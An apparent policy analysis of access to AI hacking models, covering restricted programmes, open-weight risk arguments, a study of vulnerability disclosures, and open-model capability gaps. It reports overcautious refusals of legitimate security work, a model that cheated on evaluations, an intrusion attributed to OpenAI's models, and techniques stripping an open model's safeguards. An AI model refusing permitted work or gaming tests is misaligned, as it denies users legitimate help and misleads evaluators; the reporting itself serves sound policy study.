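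OpenAI has moved towards limiting its strongest tools to a short list of users. Daybreak has thousands of participants, but only a limited number of organisations can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagree less than their statements in April suggested, and now mainly about how much capability a newly verified defender should get.

### Continued dependence on the provider

Verified access leaves all three lasting risks in place, because the model stays on the provider's servers. Anyone who breaks into the provider could also steal the identity records and activity logs that help detect attackers. The provider still sets the access criteria and can change them, and a government can override them, as happened to OpenAI in June with GPT-5.6. A correlated failure would affect every verified defender who relied on the model, as well as the customers of security firms that use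 it on their behalf.

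## The case for open models and broad public availability

Supporters of broad availability argue that restricting a model does little to stop serious attackers and leaves most defenders worse off. Some want broad hosted release, in which everyone can use the provider's strongest model but the provider still monitors them. Others want open weights.

Advocates of open models and broad public availability make three arguments, which support different policies. The first, about marginal risk, is that attackers already have capable models, so withholding another mainly hurts defenders. This supports broad hosted release but does not require open weights. The second is that more people searching for flaws will find and fix more of them, whether the model is hosted or its weights are open. The third is that nobody can withdraw a model that users run themselves, which they can do only if the weights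 are open.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models and older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps: specifying the threat, examining the risk that exists without the open model, examining the defences that exist without it, presenting evidence of the risk the release would add, considering how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and stating the remaining uncertainties.

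Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed the added risk. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe uses similar reasoning to defend broad hosted access. Attackers who used a hosted model had to set up fake accounts and persuade the model to help, and the provider's logs could later reveal their methods and targets. Saxe thinks the risk of exposure kept many of them from using the best models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, removed that risk because anyone with eight high-end AI chips can run it privately. Yet defenders could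 not get Mythos, even though Anthropic would have monitored it for misuse. Saxe concludes that the best models should reach defenders and the companies that build security products, even if some attackers also get hosted access.

Saxe's argument that monitoring deters attackers is a reason not to publish the weights of the strongest models. If it is correct, an open release of Mythos would remove that deterrent from a more capable model. But the deterrent effect is uncertain, because Saxe infers it from how little attackers seemed to use AI, without measuring it.

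The other premise is that attackers already have comparable tools. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, cites tests by the security start-up Aisle in which all eight cheap open models detected a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. However, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Aisle had given the models the sections of code that contained the flaws. Mythos had searched whole codebases and tested its own exploits. According to Mosk, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. Withholding Mythos therefore did keep some capability from attackers, although stronger open models have come out since.

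Supporters of open models can argue that skilled attackers lose little when frontier models are restricted. A security researcher told Nolan that smaller models may achieve comparable results, but that using them takes more skill, careful prompting and better tools. If so, restriction mostly affects attackers and defenders who lack those skills.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a formula. Suppose a group obtains an adequate substitute for a restricted model at a rate of λ per year. The capability that an immediate release adds for that group, measured t years later, is:

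added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute after t years. Commey's illustrative values for λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds substitutes, are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. The result reverses if the rates are 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders. Release after one year would then add about 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders, again assuming equal usefulness.

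Low-skilled attackers have almost no alternatives to the model, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. If the model is hosted, the provider can at least filter and monitor their requests, so the marginal-risk argument is stronger for broad hosted release than for open weights.

### More people searching for flaws

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. Language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and popular open-source projects. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of these fields could make up for that weakness, and defenders would need people with the same knowledge.

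Outside users could also check the provider's claims. Anthropic reported that its reviewers agreed with Mythos's severity ratings 89% of the time in a sample of 198, but Schneier noted that it had not published the false alarm rate. He asked for performance data and funded access for researchers, and wrote that the model did not have to be widely available for this. Open weights would allow more kinds of research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some studies of how models work require the weights, and that researchers cannot repeat an experiment after a provider has retired the model.

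The usual objection to equal access is that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders must guard against every possible attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems most likely to be attacked. An attacker can tolerate many failed attempts, but a bad repair could shut down a hospital.

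The R Street Institute replies with the example of a bank and an attacker who have the same model. The bank can scan its own source code continuously, and each repair permanently closes off one way in. A hypothetical example shows why repeated searches matter. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each search has a 90% chance of finding any given one. If the bank searches once and fixes what it finds, the chance that at least one flaw remains is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. After three searches, it is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%.

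This calculation assumes that the code does not change and that each search is independent. But the same model may miss the same flaw every time, so it helps to involve people with different tools and knowledge. The bank must also finish its repairs before the attacker finds a flaw. Equal access therefore helps a bank with its own security team much more than a hospital that has to wait for a supplier's patch. More searchers also produce more reports for maintainers, who were already the bottleneck in OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits.

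### Independence from providers

Arthur Mensch, the best-known advocate of the independence argument, has a commercial interest in it as chief executive of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. In "Build or surrender", an essay published on 15 October 2026, he argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He added in a Le Monde column that owners can cut off access without notice. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* cites the suspension of Fable and Mythos in June as evidence. In July, Mensch had warned that closed providers can learn about their customers' business processes from the data they store, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*.

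Hugging Face's response to the July break-in by OpenAI's models shows how a model that defenders run themselves can help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company.

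The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Hugging Face more narrowly advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Verified access could keep defenders' requests from being blocked, since Anthropic's Defense Access now covers incident response, but defenders would still have to send sensitive material to the provider.

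Running an open model also requires hardware. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so many organisations that can download the model cannot run it. Pesoli and colleagues note that users of open models no longer pay a provider for each request but must pay for computing, engineering and checking the results. Users also depend on a cloud company if they rent computing power, or on a few manufacturers if they buy chips.

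Supporters can reply that this is a weaker form of dependence. Several cloud companies can offer the same open model, so a customer can switch between them, and an organisation that owns its chips can keep using them. But if the developer stops publishing weights, users are left with a model that falls further behind newer ones each year.

Mensch accepts much of this objection. In his Le Monde column he called it a "fundamental error" to think that open models made by others would be enough for Europe. He wants Europe to build its own frontier models and computing capacity, partly because the US and China might restrict exports of AI (Politico, relayed in DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*). Independence of this kind therefore requires much more than open weights, and European models also have to compete on price. The German search engine Ecosia stopped using Mistral's models,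 and its chief executive said switching to Chinese ones had halved its costs and improved performance.

### Open release is irreversible

A developer that has published a model's weights can stop offering the download, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. They can also remove the model's safeguards.

Supporters point out that restricted access is not fully reversible either. According to *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), developers of closed models can lose control of them through hacking, leaks or copying. Good security may prevent these losses, but a developer who publishes the weights is certain to give up control.

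Commey adds that removable safeguards may still deter casual misuse, though sophisticated attackers will strip them out. This benefit has to be weighed against the legitimate work the safeguards obstruct.

Another reply is that developers can wait until similar models are already public, when one more release adds little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that comparing models at release does not establish how much harm the new one could do later. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if safeguards fail, and later modifications can weaken those safeguards further. The framework proposes setting conditions that trigger a new evaluation. Once a model is public, a bad result could prompt better defences or stop the next release, but developers could not recall the copies.

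Commey includes irreversibility as a cost in the comparison. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, an open release with safeguards is better than continued restriction when:

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Δh is the yearly harm that defenders prevent because of the release, Δb is the change in other yearly benefits, and Δm is the yearly harm from added misuse by low-skilled attackers. ΔI is the additional one-time loss expected because the model can't be recalled, and ρ is the yearly discount rate, which gives less weight to later effects.

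Suppose that each year a release helps defenders prevent $100 million of harm, brings $20 million in other benefits, and adds $70 million of harm through misuse. The net benefit is $50 million a year, worth about $143 million in total at Commey's illustrative discount rate of 35%. The release is therefore justified only if the expected irreversible loss is less than $143 million. A 1% chance of a $20 billion disaster would add $200 million to that expected loss, so the release would no longer be justified.

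Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first period followed by open release in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3%, and open release with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the model, so these figures are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent restriction did best in 32.3%, almost as often as open release with safeguards. The results show that open release can be the best policy under many plausible assumptions, but not that those assumptions are true.

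### "The Open-Weight Paradox"

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their main routes to advanced AI. If governments close that route without providing a supervised alternative, Gomes expects some users to turn to unapproved tools and others to providers outside Western rules. Countries would also become more dependent on foreign cloud services. Authorities would then see less of how people use AI, without a matching fall in risk.

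The evidence for this effect is indirect. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in restricted AI chips. Both show that people evade controls, but neither measures what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He also expects subsidized, monitored cloud access to keep more activity under supervision, so his argument is weaker against verified access than against a closed list.

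Gomes proposes four layers of control for open models, because each has gaps:

| Layer | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips that record large training runs and limit unrecorded ones | Existing chips would stay in use for years |
| Software | Safety tests before release, output filters, watermarks | Users can remove or bypass many safeguards |
| Institutions | Audits, incident reports, international standards | Enforcement is difficult when states are in conflict |
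| Liability | Legal responsibility for companies that sell unsafe modified models | Little effect on non-commercial misuse |

He suggests starting with three rules for chips. Training runs above a set size would produce a signed record. The most capable models would run only on verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also have to confirm regularly that they were following the rules, or lose some of their capabilities.

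The second rule conflicts with openness as most supporters understand it. If a model runs only on approved machines, a person who downloads it still needs someone's approval to use it. The third rule creates a similar problem for independence, because whoever controls the check-ins could restrict a user's chips. Gomes recognises that governments could abuse these controls to watch researchers, suppress competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. He proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, allowing independent auditors to inspect the records, and having the rules expire unless renewed. These safeguards would make abuse harder, but users would still depend on an outside authority to keep their models running.

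## How much defenders gain, and for how long

Restricting access makes sense only if the chosen defenders fix many software flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Public vulnerability records now show part of what Project Glasswing's members did with their early access, and tests of open-weight models give a rough idea of how long the members' lead lasted.

Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London published the most detailed study of the members' results in November 2026. He found that members disclosed many more flaws than firms without access, and that vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. His evidence that attackers were worse off is much weaker.

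### How the study works

When a software flaw becomes public, it usually gets a CVE identifier, a standard reference number. The CVE record lists the affected products and the publication date, and often credits the finder. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 entries that appear only in China's national database, and assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affects. He took attack dates from two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

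The 13 firms counted as having access are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which announced in May that it had joined. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have become members. Western firms are harder to use as a comparison after Glasswing's June expansion, because Anthropic did not name the new members. Oracle, for example, was not a launch partner, and the public record does not show whether it joined later, but its disclosures rose from 28 per month before the launch to 719 per month between June and September.

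The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For each firm and month, Mosk estimates:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws disclosed. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect all firms at once. β measures how much more members' disclosures grew than non-members' once members had access. Mosk assumes that without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate.

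Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. The 27 that Mosk identified by name each disclosed about five flaws a month before the launch, compared with 29 for the average member. They can use Chinese AI models, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days. If China had tightened its rules in April, the members would have looked better for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk found no sign that it had. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month after the launch, and independent researchers got credit for more of them than before.

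### How many more flaws members disclosed

The estimate of β is 0.784, which means that members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19), or by about 36 flaws per member per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled.

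The members were disclosing newly found flaws, not just clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of disclosures that had waited more than 90 days did not increase. AI finds memory errors most easily because a crash confirms them, but disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much. Epoch AI separately found a similar jump in serious flaws among 21 large technology firms.

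The gains were very uneven. Microsoft went from about 100 disclosures a month before the launch to 592 between June and September, and Google from 70 to 671. These two firms account for about 70% of the increase across all members. The Linux Foundation's figure barely changed, and JPMorganChase published no flaws.

### How firm the estimate is

Mosk repeated the comparison in several ways. The table gives the results as percentages.

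| Test | Change in members' disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese firms | +119% |
| Against the 27 named Chinese firms only | about +90% |
| Against Chinese and Russian firms | +119% |
| Allowing members a growth trend of their own | +99% |
| Regression on counts instead of logarithms | +211% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretending the launch came a year earlier | −3% |

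The test using a pretend launch found no effect, as it should if the method works. Leaving out any single member changed the main estimate only modestly, and statistical tests designed for small groups still found a clear increase. The Russian firms add almost nothing because the nine in the sample contributed only ten flaws.

The most important check compares the members with large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which resemble them more closely than the Chinese firms do. It gives a much smaller increase, which is only weakly significant by the usual test. This is probably partly because it covers only two months of access. The estimates against Chinese firms were also modest in the first two months, at about 27% and 68%, and the largest rises came later. Even so, no comparison with similar Western firms covers as long a period as the one behind the 120% figure.

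Some of the increase may also have come from Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February and that Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk allowed for a separate change in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, and the February change accounted for a further 57%. This split probably understates the effect of Mythos, because launch partners were already using it in March, which the test treats as part of the Opus 4.6 period. In the version based on counts, most of the increase still came with Mythos.

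The average member published about 86 more flaws a month after gaining access to Mythos than before. Its own staff found about 32% of the additional flaws, outsiders found 42%, and the rest have no recorded finder. Some of the outsiders may have worked for other members, but reports from unaffiliated individuals, who had no access, tripled. Mosk treats the eightfold rise in flaws found by members' own teams, from 4 a month to 32, as the most direct evidence that the model helped. Public AI tools or greater interest in these firms' products could explain part of the remaining increase.

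### Displaced researchers and excluded countries

Many independent researchers earn rewards, called bug bounties, by finding and reporting flaws in companies' software. Glasswing gave some of those companies a tool that could find the same flaws first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who received credit for at least one flaw in 2024, and measured how much of their work that year was on members' code.

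After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one who had not worked on it at all, but about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' software. Such researchers were as likely as before to be active in a given month, so they seem to have moved to other code rather than left the field. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have reached firms that never had the model.

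The 57% decline amounts to only about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on members' code. Their reports on members' code were also drifting downwards during 2025, so Glasswing may not have caused all of the decline. Members received about three times as many outside reports as before, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024, so they did not run short of outside help. The study does not measure changes in researchers' incomes.

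Mosk compares Glasswing to an export control because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, even though a private company set the rules. He writes that members roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to firms in the excluded countries. Disclosures in Chinese products also rose, so the gap came from members speeding up rather than Chinese firms slowing down. The data on Russia are too sparse to support a separate conclusion.

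### Did attackers lose anything?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of members' newly published flaws within a month. Relative to Chinese firms, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, but this is not a large reduction in attacks.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit falls whenever firms disclose more flaws that nobody attacks. In round figures close to Mosk's for the first three months after publication, members together disclosed about 380 flaws a month before the launch, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%. If disclosures rose by 120%, to 836, and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to 0.8%, a drop of 55%, even though no attacks had been prevented. If disclosures tripled, the share would fall by two thirds. Disclosures did roughly triple in Mosk's regression on counts, so the extra disclosures could explain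 the whole decline.

Mosk reaches the same conclusion and calls the effect "dilution". He found no significant change in the number of flaws exploited within one, two or three months, compared with large non-Chinese firms. His central estimate for the three-month count is a fall of about a third, but the 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%, so the result does not show that attacks stayed the same either.

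Whether the decline in the share is statistically significant also depends on the comparison group. Against Chinese firms, it is significant after one month but not after three, while against large non-Chinese firms, it is significant after three months but not after one. Exploited flaws are rare, and over the main study period the three-month figures include only eight in Chinese products and 59 in members' products. Mosk calls the decline suggestive.

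In this study, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers were already using when it became public. The share of members' disclosures that were zero-days fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms, while the number of zero-days, about four a month, did not change significantly. Dilution can explain this fall too. Vendors often learn about a zero-day because someone detects an attack, but a model reading code usually finds a flaw before any attack.

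The zero-day result suggests that attackers had not been using the added flaws. Members may therefore have repaired some flaws that attackers would otherwise have found later. But if this had already reduced attacks, the number of zero-days should have fallen. Mosk points out that a fall could take time to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the April to September zero-days before the launch. With only four zero-days a month, even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

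Some evidence suggests that the additional flaws were worth fixing. An automated system that predicts attacks rated them about as dangerous as earlier ones. The number of members' flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. That makes the flaws look more serious, but it also gives attackers more code to use against anyone who has not installed the fixes.

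### Repairs and the backlog

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. He used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, because it records when each flaw was reported and when it was fixed. Members fixed these flaws about as quickly as before, or faster, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still took a median of one day after publication to ship fixes for flaws in members' software.

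However, repairs were already slow before Glasswing. Members fixed only 28% of the flaws reported through this programme within 90 days, and a typical repair took about 110 days. These figures leave out flaws that still had no fix, so a vendor with thousands of them could appear to be working at normal speed.

Anthropic's own figures suggest such a backlog exists. Glasswing partners reported finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk estimates 36 additional disclosures per firm each month, or about 470 across the 13 firms. The first figure is more than 20 times the second, though they don't cover the same software, since other organisations had access and partners also searched open-source code. Mosk concludes that the ability to fix flaws may now limit progress more than the ability to find them. OpenAI's joint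 project with Trail of Bits ran into the same limit.

False alarms probably account for only a small part of the backlog. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, assessed 88 issues and confirmed 95% of them. If that rate held for all 10,000 reports, about 9,500 would describe real flaws. But the sample is small, and a confirmed flaw may be minor or already fixed.

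None of these measures covers whether users install the fix. Mosk observes when vendors and Linux distributions publish repairs, but not whether a hospital or a bank has applied them. A disclosure counts as a success in his data even if most affected systems remain open to attack. The study therefore provides good evidence that members found and fixed more flaws, but little evidence about how much safer their customers became.

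### How far behind open models are

The members' head start ended, at the latest, when attackers could download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. Both are government bodies that test models independently of their developers.

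AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The main exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI places less weight on these results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

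CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking but closer in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about four months in hacking and six months overall. The seven-month lag in the IAPS forecast now looks too long for hacking.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that other evaluations, by Graphistry and Semgrep, found almost no gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Graphistry's researchers also suspected that Z.ai had trained the model on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a technique called distillation. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, withholding a model from the public may slightly lengthen the head start by giving competitors less to copy.

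AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. The gap was still wide at that point. In exploit writing, CAISI gave Mythos Preview a score of 57.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. The weights are now public.

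By Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at developing attacks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, which had been released in June. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

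On 29 September, Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It says that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, "but those models have now arrived". It also cites CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Anthropic's test results support the comparison with Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports a rate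 of 6% for Mythos and 0% for two other popular open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One open model had therefore reached the level Mythos Preview reached in April, but open models in general had not.

Researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. Z.ai has published its own list of 2,436 vulnerabilities, so the model is already adding to the repair work as well as the threat.

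Anthropic sells competing closed models and benefits commercially from concern about open ones, which is a reason for caution about its account of GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3 refused 6% of harmful requests after Anthropic altered its weights to remove the safeguards, and Kumari reports that the altered model could still perform most of its normal tasks.

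The table lists the estimates. Each gap is the time from the closed model's release to the release of the open model that matched it.

| Tester and skill | Open model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
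| Anthropic, exploit writing | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Z.ai, finding flaws | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | About 2 months |

The public head start for Mythos Preview was therefore probably four to five months, shorter than the six to twelve months Anthropic expected in June. Many launch partners had five to six months because they had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. The organisations that joined on 2 June had three months at most. At the typical repair time of 110 days, even a flaw they found on their first day would still have been open when GLM-5.3 came out.

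Members with Mythos 5 still lead in exploit writing, and each new restricted model can extend that lead. But the lead does not protect them from flaws that a model at the level of Mythos Preview can find. In September, anyone able to run GLM-5.3 could find any of those flaws that were still unrepaired.

### Why attackers may be slower or faster than the benchmarks

A benchmark measures what a model can do under test conditions. Attackers also need to get the model running, learn to use it and succeed against a real target, so they may take longer to benefit than the release dates suggest. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes an attack there might get caught early on a well-defended network.

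Models can also score well on a test without having the skill it is meant to measure, for example by finding a leaked answer, which a real target seldom has. The security-testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

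Cost is a smaller obstacle for attackers who rent a model than for those who run one privately. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. Running an altered copy of GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. An attacker who wants to remove the safeguards and avoid leaving records with a hosting company may therefore have to find expensive hardware.

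Attackers may also move faster than the benchmarks suggest. AISI did not try to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker can spend weeks adapting a model to one kind of target. The public got the model on its release date, but Z.ai had it earlier, and other developers or governments may have comparable models they have never published.

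Most importantly, attackers do not need the best model to exploit a flaw that is already public. In another Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about a recent Chrome flaw and a second known flaw to build a working exploit that combined the two. This took eight hours and cost $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

Mosk cannot yet tell from his data which of these effects is stronger. His comparison with large non-Chinese firms covers flaws published up to May and follows each for three months, so it ends in August, the month GLM-5.3 came out. He found no additional attacks in that period, but for almost all of it no open model matched Mythos Preview. Only five of the members' flaws from the launch period had their first known attack within 90 days of disclosure, too few for him to estimate whether attackers were getting faster.

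## What those left outside lose

People outside a restricted programme can lose in four ways. They may have no access to a capability, get a weaker version, get it later than others, or get it only on burdensome terms. Most defenders, for example, have no access to GPT-6 Cyber. One of these losses can replace another. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the public got a Mythos-class model for the first time, but two months after the launch partners and with filters and a new data-retention rule.

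Late access does the least harm when the delay is short. The Next Web reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in June and released it to the public in July. A delay of a few weeks matters little unless attackers are about to catch up. Fable 5 came out about two months before the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and Glasswing members typically took about 110 days to repair a reported flaw. At that pace, many flaws that outsiders found with Fable would still have been open when GLM-5.3 arrived.

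### Refusals of legitimate work

Ordinary users of public models mostly get weaker access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that the filters on OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity prompts. Anthropic said a filter passed a request to an older model in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

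That average is compatible with a heavy burden on a few professions. If security and biology specialists accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and the filters interrupted all of those and no others, the overall rate would be 4%, within Anthropic's figure. Security researchers complained within 48 hours of Fable 5's release that its filters blocked legitimate defensive work, according to TokenKarma's summary of a TechCrunch report.

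Anthropic apologised for one restriction that week, a hidden limit on using Fable 5 to develop other AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company made the limit visible and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its filters.

Vetted users face refusals too. Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's filters around the model, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse some requests. This is why GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost every request in OpenAI's August test under Blue. Full approval did not always help either, as GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model, completed 57.3% of the same requests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

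Blue members did no better in November. On RemoteExploitBench, which tests attacks on remote systems, GPT-6 Astra refused every task under Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably had about 20.

Neither result measures the rate of wrongful refusals. The August test covered advanced work such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits. One sample prompt asked for a tool to get around a Mac's password store and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome. Both a penetration tester and a thief might need such a tool. Measuring wrongful refusals would require a set of requests from people known to be doing authorised work.

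### Independent researchers and small firms

Max Justicz, the technology chief of a robotics start-up, looks for software flaws as a hobby. He had once found a flaw in software that the Debian Project maintains, so he gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same code through Daybreak Blue and asked for "bugs as bad or worse". Two hours later he had one that could let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Debian patched it, and nobody is known to have exploited it. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits.

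Blue refused 98% of the requests in OpenAI's test, but he succeeded with it because his requests were different. He used it to find flaws in code, which is its intended purpose. The lower tier was valuable for this kind of work, and a closed list would have denied him access to it.

Justicz also told Fernholz that OpenAI appeared to have "nerfed" Blue recently, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. This is one user's impression, but OpenAI's decision to keep standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 for Blue members is consistent with it. Justicz says he joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, which also gives OpenAI a reason for caution.

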